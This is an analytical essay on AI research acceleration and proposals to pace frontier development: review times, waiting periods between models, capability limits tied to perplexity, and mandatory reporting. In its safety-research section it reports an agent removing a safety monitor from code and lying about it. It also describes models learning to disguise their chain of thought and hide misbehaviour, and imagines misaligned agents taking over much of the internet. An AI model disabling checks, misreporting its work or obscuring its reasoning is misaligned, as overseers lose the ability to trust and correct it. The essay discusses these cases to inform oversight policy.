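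Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance and hard to rule out. Most of the speed-up could happen inside companies, with few visible effects until powerful systems start operating outside them. Despite their differences, participants broadly agreed that this was possible and justified preparing now. That is a good reason not to delay oversight until there is a consensus on speed. The clearest evidence against a bottleneck would be research accelerating past it, and by then overseers would have little time to respond.

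### Whether AI can speed up its own oversight

The main reply to the review-time argument is that AI also speeds up safety work. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, and AI tools could shorten reviews. How much this helps depends on how long the work that still needs people takes. If AI did everything else in an 11-week review instantly, the review would keep up only if the human part took no more than about eight days at a multiplier of 10, or a day and a half at 52.

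Past advances in safety partly support the reply. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives two examples of how closely they have been tied to advances in capability. Training models on human feedback was important for building the first AI assistants, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Faster capabilities research could therefore bring new safety methods.

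Researchers at OpenAI recorded 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, because new staff joined and existing staff changed focus. But agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. Even if the whole 77% increase came after May, human safety work per hour of agent work would have fallen by more than 80%. Oversight did not necessarily weaken by that much, since much agent work is harmless and agents can check one another, but people can't close the gap by working more hours.

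Safety research also needs computing power. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that Anthropic had recently put about 6% of its research compute into safety. If that share stays constant, safety compute grows as fast as total research compute, so the figure doesn't show that safety is falling behind. But for safety to catch up, Anthropic would have to raise the share or get more from each unit of compute.

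AI may also be an unreliable helper in safety research. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but if researchers can't trust an agent's account of its own work, they have to check the work themselves, at human speed.

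Safety is also harder to measure than training efficiency, which a computer can score easily. A model that hides misbehaviour may appear to be getting safer. Chan and colleagues argue that this could make safety research harder to accelerate, since AI improves fastest where it gets a clear signal of success.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Pachocki gives several reasons why OpenAI can rely on the chain of thought less than before. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages during training. That can teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without written reasoning.

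Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but said that progress in alignment might not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. Two months later, Pachocki wrote that AI would help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match a full acceleration in pretraining, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from someone who sees OpenAI's unreleased models and has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

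### When speed matters less

The speed of progress matters mainly because it determines how many chances people have to find problems on the way. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and a company ends up with much the same model whether it reaches a given level slowly or quickly. In AI 2027's example of diminishing returns, research reaches its limits after at most 6.3 years of algorithmic progress, counting a threefold improvement as one year. At a multiplier of 2, that progress would take just over three years, enough time for about 15 consecutive 11-week reviews. A multiplier of 10 would leave time for about three reviews, and at a multiplier of 52, the progress would be over before the first review ended.

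Years of algorithmic progress per week can't measure danger without some idea of what each year of progress brings. Even the fastest case might be manageable if the progress led only to cheaper versions of today's models, but a multiplier of 2 would already be too high if a single year of progress led to a model that people couldn't control.

People also still direct the research. At OpenAI, they set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output. Reporter.gr reports that Claude could lead about 26% of research and development tasks at Anthropic in September, up from none in February, but that no task ran without human involvement. "Leading" a task meant carrying it out from start to finish on a simple instruction, under human supervision.

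As long as agents make frequent mistakes, research can't easily outpace the people checking it. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work which looks finished often needs substantial correction. Human attention then limits the pace of both research and oversight. But researchers check whether code works and whether a model scores well, and passing those checks doesn't show that the model is safe. As agents become more reliable, the need for correction will slow research less.

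Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that recursive self-improvement is the right description of what is happening. Toner and colleagues report that some observers compare AI tools to spreadsheets replacing paper. The comparison is reasonable for a tool that people direct step by step. It fits less well when agents work longer hours than the staff and complete hours-long tasks alone, though such agents still fall short of a system that builds its own successor.

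### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, researchers at several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which all might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

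Anthropic's chief executive took up the cause on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the acceleration of research since the summer and the Hugging Face attacks as reasons for slowing down. A more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures. The essay proposes three steps:

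- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Suppose that reaching a critical ability requires as much progress as used to take two years. The table shows how much companies would have to slow down to gain one extra year.

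| Multiplier | Time until the critical ability | Pace that adds a year | Slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 weeks | 1 | 2-fold |
| 10 | 10 weeks | 1.7 | 6-fold |
| 52 | 2 weeks | 1.9 | 27-fold |

At a multiplier of 2, companies could gain the year by returning to their old pace, but at a multiplier of 52 they would have to give up nearly all the speed automation had brought, and agree to do so within days. An agreement on pacing is therefore most realistic before an explosion begins, which is also when there is the least evidence that one is needed.

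Embedded evaluators would remain useful at higher speeds than a one-off study, because they already know the company and don't have to negotiate access each time. At a multiplier of 10, a weekly check covers ten weeks of progress at the earlier pace, which may be manageable with AI tools. At 52, it covers a year's worth. The evaluators' usefulness also depends on how much they can see. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes the commitment but finds that companies, partly to protect their intellectual property, have not delivered the full access they promised.

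The leaders of several rival companies backed the essay, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access, and Nadella did not want a handful of companies to control the process. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address the review problem, because companies use new models in their research before releasing them.

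President Trump rejected a slowdown two days later, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe (The Indian Express, *The AI safety debate*). China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

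Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and that his colleague Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. The researcher David Krueger wants an immediate international moratorium on building more powerful AI. A moratorium wouldn't require measuring the multiplier, but companies and governments would have to agree to it and verify compliance.

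Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. This doubt finds some support in Anthropic's share prospectus, which, according to Zvi, says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". However, Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice in a field where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

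### Waiting periods between models

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop its successors. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for any newly trained model that advances the frontier, though the model may do safety work during that time.

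A wait slows the feedback loop even if it doesn't slow the research itself, because the old model keeps working. Suppose that each new model doubles the pace. Going from a multiplier of 2 to 52 then takes about five new models, and five waits add up to:

- 10 weeks at 14 days each
- 10 months at 60 days each
- 15 months at 90 days each

The longer waits would therefore give people much more warning if they began at a multiplier of 2, but would help less if research had already sped up. At a multiplier of 10, the old model would make 20 to 30 months of progress at the earlier pace during a wait of 60 to 90 days. At 52, it would make 9 to 13 years of progress, if that much were possible, so the model under review would be obsolete before it could begin work. Waiting periods also do little to stop a company from running the old model more efficiently, which adds researchers to the workforce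 without a new model.

The rule would have to define carefully what counts as a new model, or companies could avoid the wait by updating an old one in small steps. It would also have to cover the computing power that restrictions free up. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, teams shifted most of the affected computing power to other models. OpenAI concludes that debates about pacing should address where such computing power goes.

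Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan relies on a regulator whom nobody has aligned, and that such rules would favour companies with large legal teams. By contrast, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Passing any such law would also take time. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves its chances, but Trump could still veto it.

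### Pachocki's limit on the level of ability

In September, Pachocki called for governments to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into mandatory conditions for further development. In November, he proposed a limit based on perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would agree not to pass it until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits could follow, each with its own milestone.

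A limit on how capable a model may become, rather than on how fast it improves, doesn't become obsolete just because the multiplier is higher. Companies would reach the limit sooner, then wait as long as the safety research took. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining and stop a run that gets too close to the limit. At a multiplier of 2, this could work well if companies agreed on a limit in time.

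It is hard to decide where to set a safe limit. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI expects transformative new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Models had already gained such abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, and nobody had predicted which would appear at which score. A safe limit would therefore have to leave a wide margin.

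Perplexity also misses gains from reasoning and later training, such as those made in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At a multiplier of 10, companies could make that much progress in about four months while staying within the limit, and at 52 in about three weeks. They could also use the wait to make permitted models cheaper to run, and so deploy many more AI researchers. The "other measurements" in the proposal would have to cover these gains, so at high speeds they matter at least as much as perplexity.

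IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Microsoft supports more transparency, but The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to a limit when OpenAI announced the idea. Without a defined milestone, safety researchers have no clear target and companies can't know how long they would have to wait.

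### Reporting acceleration while there is time to respond

Any rule about pace requires someone to measure it. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says any leading developer could regularly publish figures like its own, using a public method. Outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and Toner and colleagues note that early transparency laws don't focus on research automation.

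Some of the most useful figures are commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study showed. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. But totals could hide one company whose research was accelerating much faster than the rest. METR has also proposed a way to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of frontier AI.

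At a multiplier of 2, each quarterly report would cover about six months of progress at the earlier pace, which is frequent enough to show a trend and leave time to respond. At a multiplier of 10, each would cover two and a half years. A capabilities index usually takes two or three months to show that the pace has doubled, so regulators would also need figures that change earlier, such as the amount of research that AI agents do unaided and how companies divide their computing power.

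At one year of algorithmic progress per week, a quarterly report would cover 13 years of progress. OpenAI's September report appeared about three weeks after the mid-August figures it contained, so at that speed the figures would have been about three years of progress out of date. Companies could send data to a regulator automatically every day, but people would still need time to interpret it and agree on what to do. Reporting could work at that speed only if the regulator had decided beforehand which figures would justify stopping a training run, and had the power to stop it without further deliberation.
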